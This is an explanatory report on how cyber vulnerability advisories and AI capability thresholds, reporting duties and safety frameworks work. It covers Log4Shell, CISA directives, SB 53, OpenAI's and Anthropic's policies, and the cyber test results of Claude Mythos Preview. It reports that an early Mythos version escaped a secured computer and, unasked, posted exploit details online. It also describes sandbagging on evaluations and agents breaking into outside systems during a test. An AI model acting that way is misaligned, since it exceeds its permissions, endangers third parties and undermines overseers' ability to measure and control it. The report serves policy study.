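| 18 and 28 December | Researchers' further discoveries lead to two more rounds of patches |

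The fix was visible for several days before ordinary users could install a finished version. The Board thought it reasonable to assume BoundaryX had learned of the flaw from Apache's test version, but could not confirm it. Apache had considered an embargo impractical because so many products used Log4j. The Board suggested that open-source projects may need to publish advisories at the same time as fixes.

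CISA's emergency directive *ED 22-02* (2021) brought the deadline forward by only one day. It mattered more because it covered the many products containing Log4j that still had no patch, for which an order to install updates was useless. The directive required agencies to find every affected internet-facing system and then patch it, apply a listed workaround or disconnect it. Agencies also had to assume that intruders had already got in and look for signs of them.

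One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. As with H1N1, a mild outcome could mean that the alarm was exaggerated or that the response worked. The Board could not tell which, because many organisations kept no records of such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary. But the danger was real, because criminals used the flaw for ransomware within weeks.

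### New deadlines in 2026

In June 2026 CISA replaced the two-week rule. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines by four yes-or-no questions. Is the system exposed to the internet or another public network? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would a successful attack give total control, and not just partial control? The 16 possible combinations, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out in full, reduce to this:

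| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days | At least three answers are yes |
| 14 days | In the catalogue, with at most one other yes; or exposed, not in the catalogue, and either automatable or giving total control |
| 60 days | Exposed only; automatable only; or automatable and giving total control on a system that is not exposed |
| Next scheduled major upgrade | No answer is yes, or total control only |

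The most urgent flaws listed in the catalogue also require a check for intruders. These flaws give an attacker total control and are either exposed or open to automated attack.

An agency may now have only three days to fix a flaw that nobody has exploited, if the system is exposed and an attacker could automate the attack and take total control. The old catalogue rule applied only after someone had been attacked. CISA can still set shorter deadlines. In late October 2026, it gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in the programming language PHP (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

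CISA offset the tighter deadlines by relaxing others. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that CISA official Chris Butera said the agency chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet the longer deadline. CISA found that only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Paubox attributes these figures to a single large agency, so other agencies may have a heavier load. Agencies got 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to put some of the new procedures in place. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

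Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers, rather than users, to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The duty covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to another device or a network. Before that date, disclosure was mainly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

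The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, or within a month for a severe incident. According to Commission guidance quoted by TechTarget, companies are expected to update their reports as they learn more. They can therefore easily report early on thin evidence, as countries can when they notify WHO.

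Reports go through one platform to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. Except in rare cases, they go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. The national team passes them on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but can delay this on security grounds. The delay matters because a report may describe a flaw that has no patch yet. When the law was in draft, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that a government store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals.

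A Chinese law gives reason to take the worry seriously. ACM Queue's *The Bike Shed* says that the law requires companies to tell a ministry about a flaw within two days, and that Alibaba told the ministry about Log4j only on 13 December. Press reports said the government punished Alibaba, but the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm this. The Board feared that such laws might let the Chinese government exploit flaws before they are patched, and that punishing Alibaba would discourage others from telling software makers first. The EU requires reports only once attackers are using a flaw, when secrecy protects users much less.

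### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many warnings respond less to each one. Log4j responders had this problem within three weeks, when teams that had just finished patching had to start again. The Cyber Safety Review Board described "patching fatigue" and burnout. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, which delayed its work on other flaws.

A hypothetical example shows how extra warnings can reduce protection. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws every two weeks and receives 10 urgent warnings in that time, each with a 20% chance of a real attack. It fixes all 10 and prevents an average of 2 attacks. The agency then adds 10 warnings about real flaws, each with a 2% chance of attack. If the warnings look alike, the team fixes a random half of the 20 and prevents an average of only 1.1 attacks. If the agency ranks the warnings by risk, the team can fix the 10 riskiest flaws and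 again prevent an average of 2 attacks.

Verizon's figures fit this picture. The median organisation had 11 flaws from CISA's catalogue to fix in the earlier year, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that this number rose by roughly 50% in the later year. Organisations fully fixed 38% of these flaws in the earlier year and 26% in the later one, which works out to about four flaws each year. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it looks more like teams are working at full capacity than ignoring advisories. More alarming advisories would not help teams that are already at capacity.

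Warnings can also overwhelm the people who write patches. CIS cites two programmes for receiving reports of flaws, one run by the open-source project cURL and one by the company HackerOne, that closed because of their backlogs. CISA's permission to leave most flaws until the next upgrade is therefore as much a safety measure as its three-day deadline. But CISA almost never withdraws a warning. It removes a flaw from the catalogue only if the patch does more harm than the flaw, and only until the maker repairs the patch. It has good reason to keep old warnings, because Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old.

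### When the danger is a model's ability

An advisory works because it names one flaw and one fix. An AI model that becomes much better at finding flaws may expose thousands at once, in products from hundreds of makers, and there is no patch for the ability itself. When discovered, such an ability would meet none of the three conditions for CISA's catalogue, because it would have no CVE number, no clear remedy and no victims. The developer would probably have nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act either, because the flaws are in other companies' products and nobody has exploited them yet.

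Coordinated disclosure also works less well when flaws are found in large numbers. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had produced 23,019 findings through Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in widely used software with AI. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries, about one in 180, and counted more than 150 that had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline without publication. A finder who publishes a single flaw on day 90 can expect the embarrassed maker to hurry. But publishing thousands on deadline would expose many unpatched flaws to attackers, while ignoring the deadline would remove the pressure on makers to fix them.

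Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped. Attackers had used only one of the 126 published Glasswing flaws. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. New CVE entries rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. This is decent evidence that AI had not yet set off a wave of attacks. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the ability is, because defenders already know about the published flaws, and exploitation often comes months later. An attacker with a similar model would be looking for the other 22,893 Glasswing flaws, or for flaws nobody has recorded.

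A rough equivalent of an embargo is for a developer to give a new model to software makers and other defenders first, so that they can find and patch flaws while the ability to find them is still scarce. Like the embargo that Apache thought impractical, this head start lasts only until someone else catches up, in this case a rival developer with a comparable model. It is worth much less if defenders still take 43 days to install a patch.

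A warning about an ability also gives readers less to act on than a warning about a specific flaw. A company that receives an advisory about a flaw can at least try to check whether it uses the affected product. Even that was hard with Log4j, and the Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used it. A company told that a new model can break into most software learns only that it should have a list of its systems and a fast way to patch them, which it needed before the warning. CISA's June directive is probably the most practical response of this kind so far. It shortens the time agencies have to fix the worst flaws, whether people or AI find them, and does not name a model or try to restrict one. CISA gave attackers' use of AI as one of its reasons, and WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*,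 a notice to US water utilities, pointed to the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

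## The first triggers for AI: compute, test results and reporting duties, 2023 to 2025

CISA's deadlines apply to flaws that somebody has already found. The first rules for AI models applied at an earlier stage, based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a compute threshold is the amount at which duties begin. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer has to pay for the machines, so it knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, while experts can argue for weeks about what a model can do.

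### Two lines drawn in computation

US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, more than any publicly known model had then used. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a company above the main threshold had to give the government notice of its training plans, an outline of how it would limit the hazards, and the results of red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. But the order did not require particular tests, or a report when a model showed a particular ability. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

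The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

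The Commission may also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider test results, the number of users and the quality of the training data. This power suits a capability jump better than the presumption does, because the Commission can base its decision on what the model does. However, a developer whose model is below the line has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission or the panel must find out about the ability some other way.

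Two OpenAI models illustrate how a compute threshold can miss a jump in capability. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that o1 scored 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that its successor o3 scored 25% months later. OpenAI has not published how much computation went into either model. But both were reasoning models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Suppose a model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer then uses another 10% on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards good answers. The total is now 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The model was already above the European threshold and is still below the American one, so it crosses no new compute threshold, however much its abilities have improved.

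Some of the gain can also come after training. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, measured a score of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. An earlier version had reached 25%, probably in part because OpenAI let it use more computation on each question. A threshold on training compute does not count that extra computation.

Better algorithms also weaken the thresholds. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have taken 10^25 by the beginning of 2026. The Commission can update its threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, but it first has to notice that the threshold is out of date.

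In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue that computation should be the main trigger for a worldwide pause in training. Tests miss dangers nobody thought to test for, they argue, while computation is easy to measure and lets officials act before a dangerous model exists. They would use a broad set of tests to adjust the threshold, lowering it when a model matched earlier performance with less computation. A computation threshold is a good way to choose which developers to watch, but it gives a supervisor little help with a model that already exists, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do.

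### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy built on such thresholds, which it had worked on with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The researcher Holden Karnofsky later called the general form an "if-then commitment": if a model has ability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can agree on such a commitment while disagreeing about whether the danger is close.

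At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their policies, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty had not.

An if-then commitment works like a regulatory trigger, except that the company sets the condition, runs the test and takes the action, and the government is at most notified. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body of any model that needed more than its basic safeguards, and Google DeepMind promised to share information with the authorities when a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels.

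### From test to safeguard at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
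| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024 |

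OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It gives the model the best available tools and tests a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to improve the same model's performance. If the scores are inconclusive, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts.

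The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report must list the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision, with no public authority involved at any stage.

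The framework is better suited to a capability jump than a compute threshold is, for two reasons. It covers minor updates and smaller copies of a model if they show an unexpectedly large gain. It also covers old models whose conditions of use change, for instance if OpenAI decides to publish the weights. Its weakness is that the scores only inform the panel's judgement, so a model can exceed a score fixed in advance and still pass if the panel finds other evidence more convincing.

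### The first activations, 2025

Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adopted that month allowed it to release a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if the next level of safeguards, called ASL-3, was in place. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it did not conclude that it was. It added filters against dangerous questions and stronger protection for the model's weights.

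OpenAI acted on similar grounds in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The company had outlined its preparations in June, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It applied the High safeguards even though it had no definite evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

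Neither company had proof of danger. But filters on a narrow range of biology questions inconvenience only some researchers, so C is small and even a modest probability of danger justifies the filters.

Cyber abilities rose faster. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected further gains and began to plan and test as though each new model could reach High, which gives it time to build safeguards before a model scores unexpectedly well. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

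### The first Critical model, 2026

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and it told the public the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

Other OpenAI agents had also caused alarm in an earlier test of hacking skill, when they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to both Astra and the break-ins by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run for longer. Monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computation as the work it covered.

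OpenAI had decided by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, the model found and used two zero-days. In trials led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

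OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including work by defenders, more than it wanted in the long run, and it accepted some false alarms.

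These dates fit the framework's text only loosely. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. Some training of Astra continued under tighter controls. OpenAI announced the Critical finding and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, less than four weeks after the first warning. The safeguards may well have been good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had further layers of protection beyond the refusals. But OpenAI had published no Critical standard to compare these figures with, and it had both raised the warning and judged the safeguards itself.

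OpenAI has since added to its rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing the framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections by stage: isolated environments during research; tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and close monitoring during internal use; and measures against misuse at release.

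### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 of 8 July, therefore separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model able to automate AI research only in limited cases, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors.

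*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change and that it remains more protective than the rival.

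Much of what remains in Anthropic's policy is a duty to publish. The company must issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

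The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking, the skill in which Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend. An internal model whose only jump was in hacking would not by itself start the 30-day period.

### What developers must report by law

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their Californian report at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. They recommended a system for reporting harmful events after release, partly because it would show where existing regulators could act. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which is narrower and less strict than the bill he had vetoed. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and have annual revenue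 above $500 million.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do not sign it must show compliance another way.

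| Rule | What starts the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | 2 weeks | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code | A new model going on the market | The Commission's AI Office | By release | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code | A serious incident | AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 August 2025 |
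| SB 53 | A new frontier model | The public | At release | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually every 3 months | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
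| RAISE Act | A safety incident | New York State | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. A December 2025 presidential order opposed state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

Both state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes if-then commitments enforceable, although companies still choose their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules, while OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

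The shortest deadlines in the table start from an incident, which usually means that somebody has already been harmed. Under SB 53, however, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape controls or monitoring, even if no one has been harmed. This duty applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that an unreleased model can break into most corporate networks, and nobody has misused it. The discovery does not trigger California's 24-hour or 15-day reporting deadlines, and it would not trigger New York's 72-hour deadline. California may learn of the ability from the next quarterly summary, perhaps in June, or from what the developer publishes at release. In Europe, the developer may have sent its notice about computation months earlier, before the ability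 existed, and its report on the model is due by release. A supervisor that relied on these rules could easily learn of the ability too late.

The EU Code comes closest to a duty triggered by what a model can do. Developers must define risk tiers by their models' capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier already reached. They must also set "trigger points" for lighter evaluations during a model's life, and update their report to the AI Office if a change in the model undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. But the developer decides whether that case still holds. The Commission's power to restrict a model comes from the AI Act, not the Code.

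### A proposal to report the ability itself

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a way to fill this gap in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one that helps both attackers and defenders, such as finding software flaws. The proposal has three roles:

- Finders report evidence of such an ability. They may be developers, outside testers or anyone else who discovers it, and the law could make reporting compulsory for some of them.
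- A coordinator in the US government receives the reports, works out which ones matter and passes them on.
- Defenders analyse the danger further and respond. They include the agencies responsible for areas such as cybersecurity or public health, and companies that can protect their own systems.

The design resembles both the disclosure of software flaws and WHO's confidential notifications, and it might give defenders weeks to prepare. Such a channel can be very quick. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time to inform the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

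One difficulty is that defenders cannot patch another company's model. They can only repair whatever it might attack, restrict what it might help people obtain, or ask the developer to wait. Another is that before release, the developer is often the only one who could find a dangerous ability, and it may prefer not to report it. The coordinator would also hold a list of dangerous abilities and the companies that possess them, which would attract spies. Still, a report takes so little effort that the scheme would be worthwhile even if it worked only occasionally. Neither California nor New York adopted the scheme.

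### Objections to thresholds

Many dangers grow gradually, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity depends on automation, even though models could greatly strengthen human hackers well before the models automate anything. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out an earlier form of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

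Anthropic has responded by relying less on fixed lists of safeguards and more on an overall argument about risk. METR's policy director warned that giving up yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises in small steps and nobody ever has to act. This is a serious drawback, because even an arbitrary line gives outsiders a date on which they can ask why a company did nothing. Several lines with increasingly strong responses are better than one. A framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

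A threshold also needs a safety margin, because a model may pass the dangerous level before the next test. Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests.

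If an ability doubles every d months and is tested every t months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests. AISI's older estimate for cyber tasks was a doubling every 8 months, which gives a factor of about 1.3 if tests come every 3 months. Its newer estimate of 4.7 months gives a factor of 2.4 if tests come every 6 months. If the next model were also seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was at developing exploits, the factor would be 6.8. The threshold would then have to be set at about a seventh of the dangerous level, and many harmless models would cross it.

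The solution is to attach only a minor requirement, such as reporting, to the low threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. Technical staff would report to the project's leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computation by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability from a fixed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for a pause.

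The complaint that companies grade themselves is harder to answer. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses created minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders had no reliable way to discover the lapses themselves or check that judgement.

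*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits with four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice but still relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends that leading developers soon adopt the second level, which gives auditors more access to confidential material. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company.

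Audits are also slow. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. A review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. An audit can establish in advance whether a company tests properly, but it cannot determine what a new model can do in the few days a supervisor may have. To assess a model that quickly, someone outside the company needs to have access to it already, as government institutes do under their testing agreements with developers.

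Finally, a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy is to look for test methods that overcome this, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. Assuming an upper limit is sensible, but nobody has a dependable way to calculate it. Compute thresholds are useful here despite their faults, because a model cannot change the amount of computation used to train it. If a model was trained with ten times as much computation as its predecessor but scores no better on a dangerous skill, the supervisor should ask for another test before accepting the result.

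## Claude Mythos Preview and the size of its jump, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Its staff had found that the model was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software, and they feared that attackers would use it. Nothing required the company to withhold the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the model, confirms that the decision did not come from that policy.

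By then Anthropic's employees had been using the model for six weeks. Early training results had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before giving it to staff widely, on 24 February. The check missed a lot. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so by gaining broad access to the internet, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when staff first used them.

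A misconfigured publishing system revealed the model before its announcement by exposing an Anthropic blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The post warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

### Anthropic's own tests

Breaking into software requires finding a flaw and building an exploit that uses it. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, using figures from the system card and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

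| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a short description, with one attempt at each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in part of the browser into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| OSS-Fuzz | Cause the most serious failure possible in about 1,000 open-source projects, graded from 1 to 5 | One failure at grade 3, none higher | Full control of 10 programs (grade 5) |

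The Firefox result is the most striking. The 181 successes measure how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in the browser, but they greatly overstate how many different break-ins it could devise, because almost all of them used the same two flaws. The system card describes 250 attempts, starting from 50 groups of crashes, on a version of the software without some of the browser's usual defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both tests it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

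Because a model may have seen known flaws in its training data, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search real software for unreported ones. They say it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The whole search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a working exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

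Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A regulator that looked only for models with special training in hacking would have missed this one. Mythos Preview also improved in mathematics, scoring 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing competition, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6.

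Outsiders could check little of this in April, because software makers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws and Anthropic could not safely describe them. The company published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document later that produces the same string. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that the company had the same report in April. A matching hash does not show that a flaw is serious, but a regulator could use the method to hold a developer to a claim without making the details public.

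### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders the model first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to eventually release models of this strength to everybody, after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

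Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Automatic monitors checked for signs of misuse but did not block requests, because defenders also need to write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. The scheme's safety therefore depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners and keeping everyone else out.

The danger was uncertain, but if it had turned out to be small, restricting access would have done little harm beyond lost sales for Anthropic and inconvenience to customers who had never had the model. Defenders at the largest software makers kept nearly all of the benefit, while hospitals and small companies outside the group had to wait for others to fix the software they used. In late April, the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access, citing national security, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*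 (2026).

### What outsiders measured

AISI ran the most informative outside tests. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to achieve a complete takeover in The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample, though. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and completed none. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about 11% of the time. The average number of steps completed, 22 compared with 16, is better evidence because it counts progress in every attempt.

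AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favour only about 0.5% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers. AISI points out that a notable jump can therefore come without a new model release. A reporting duty triggered only by a new model release would not cover such a gain.

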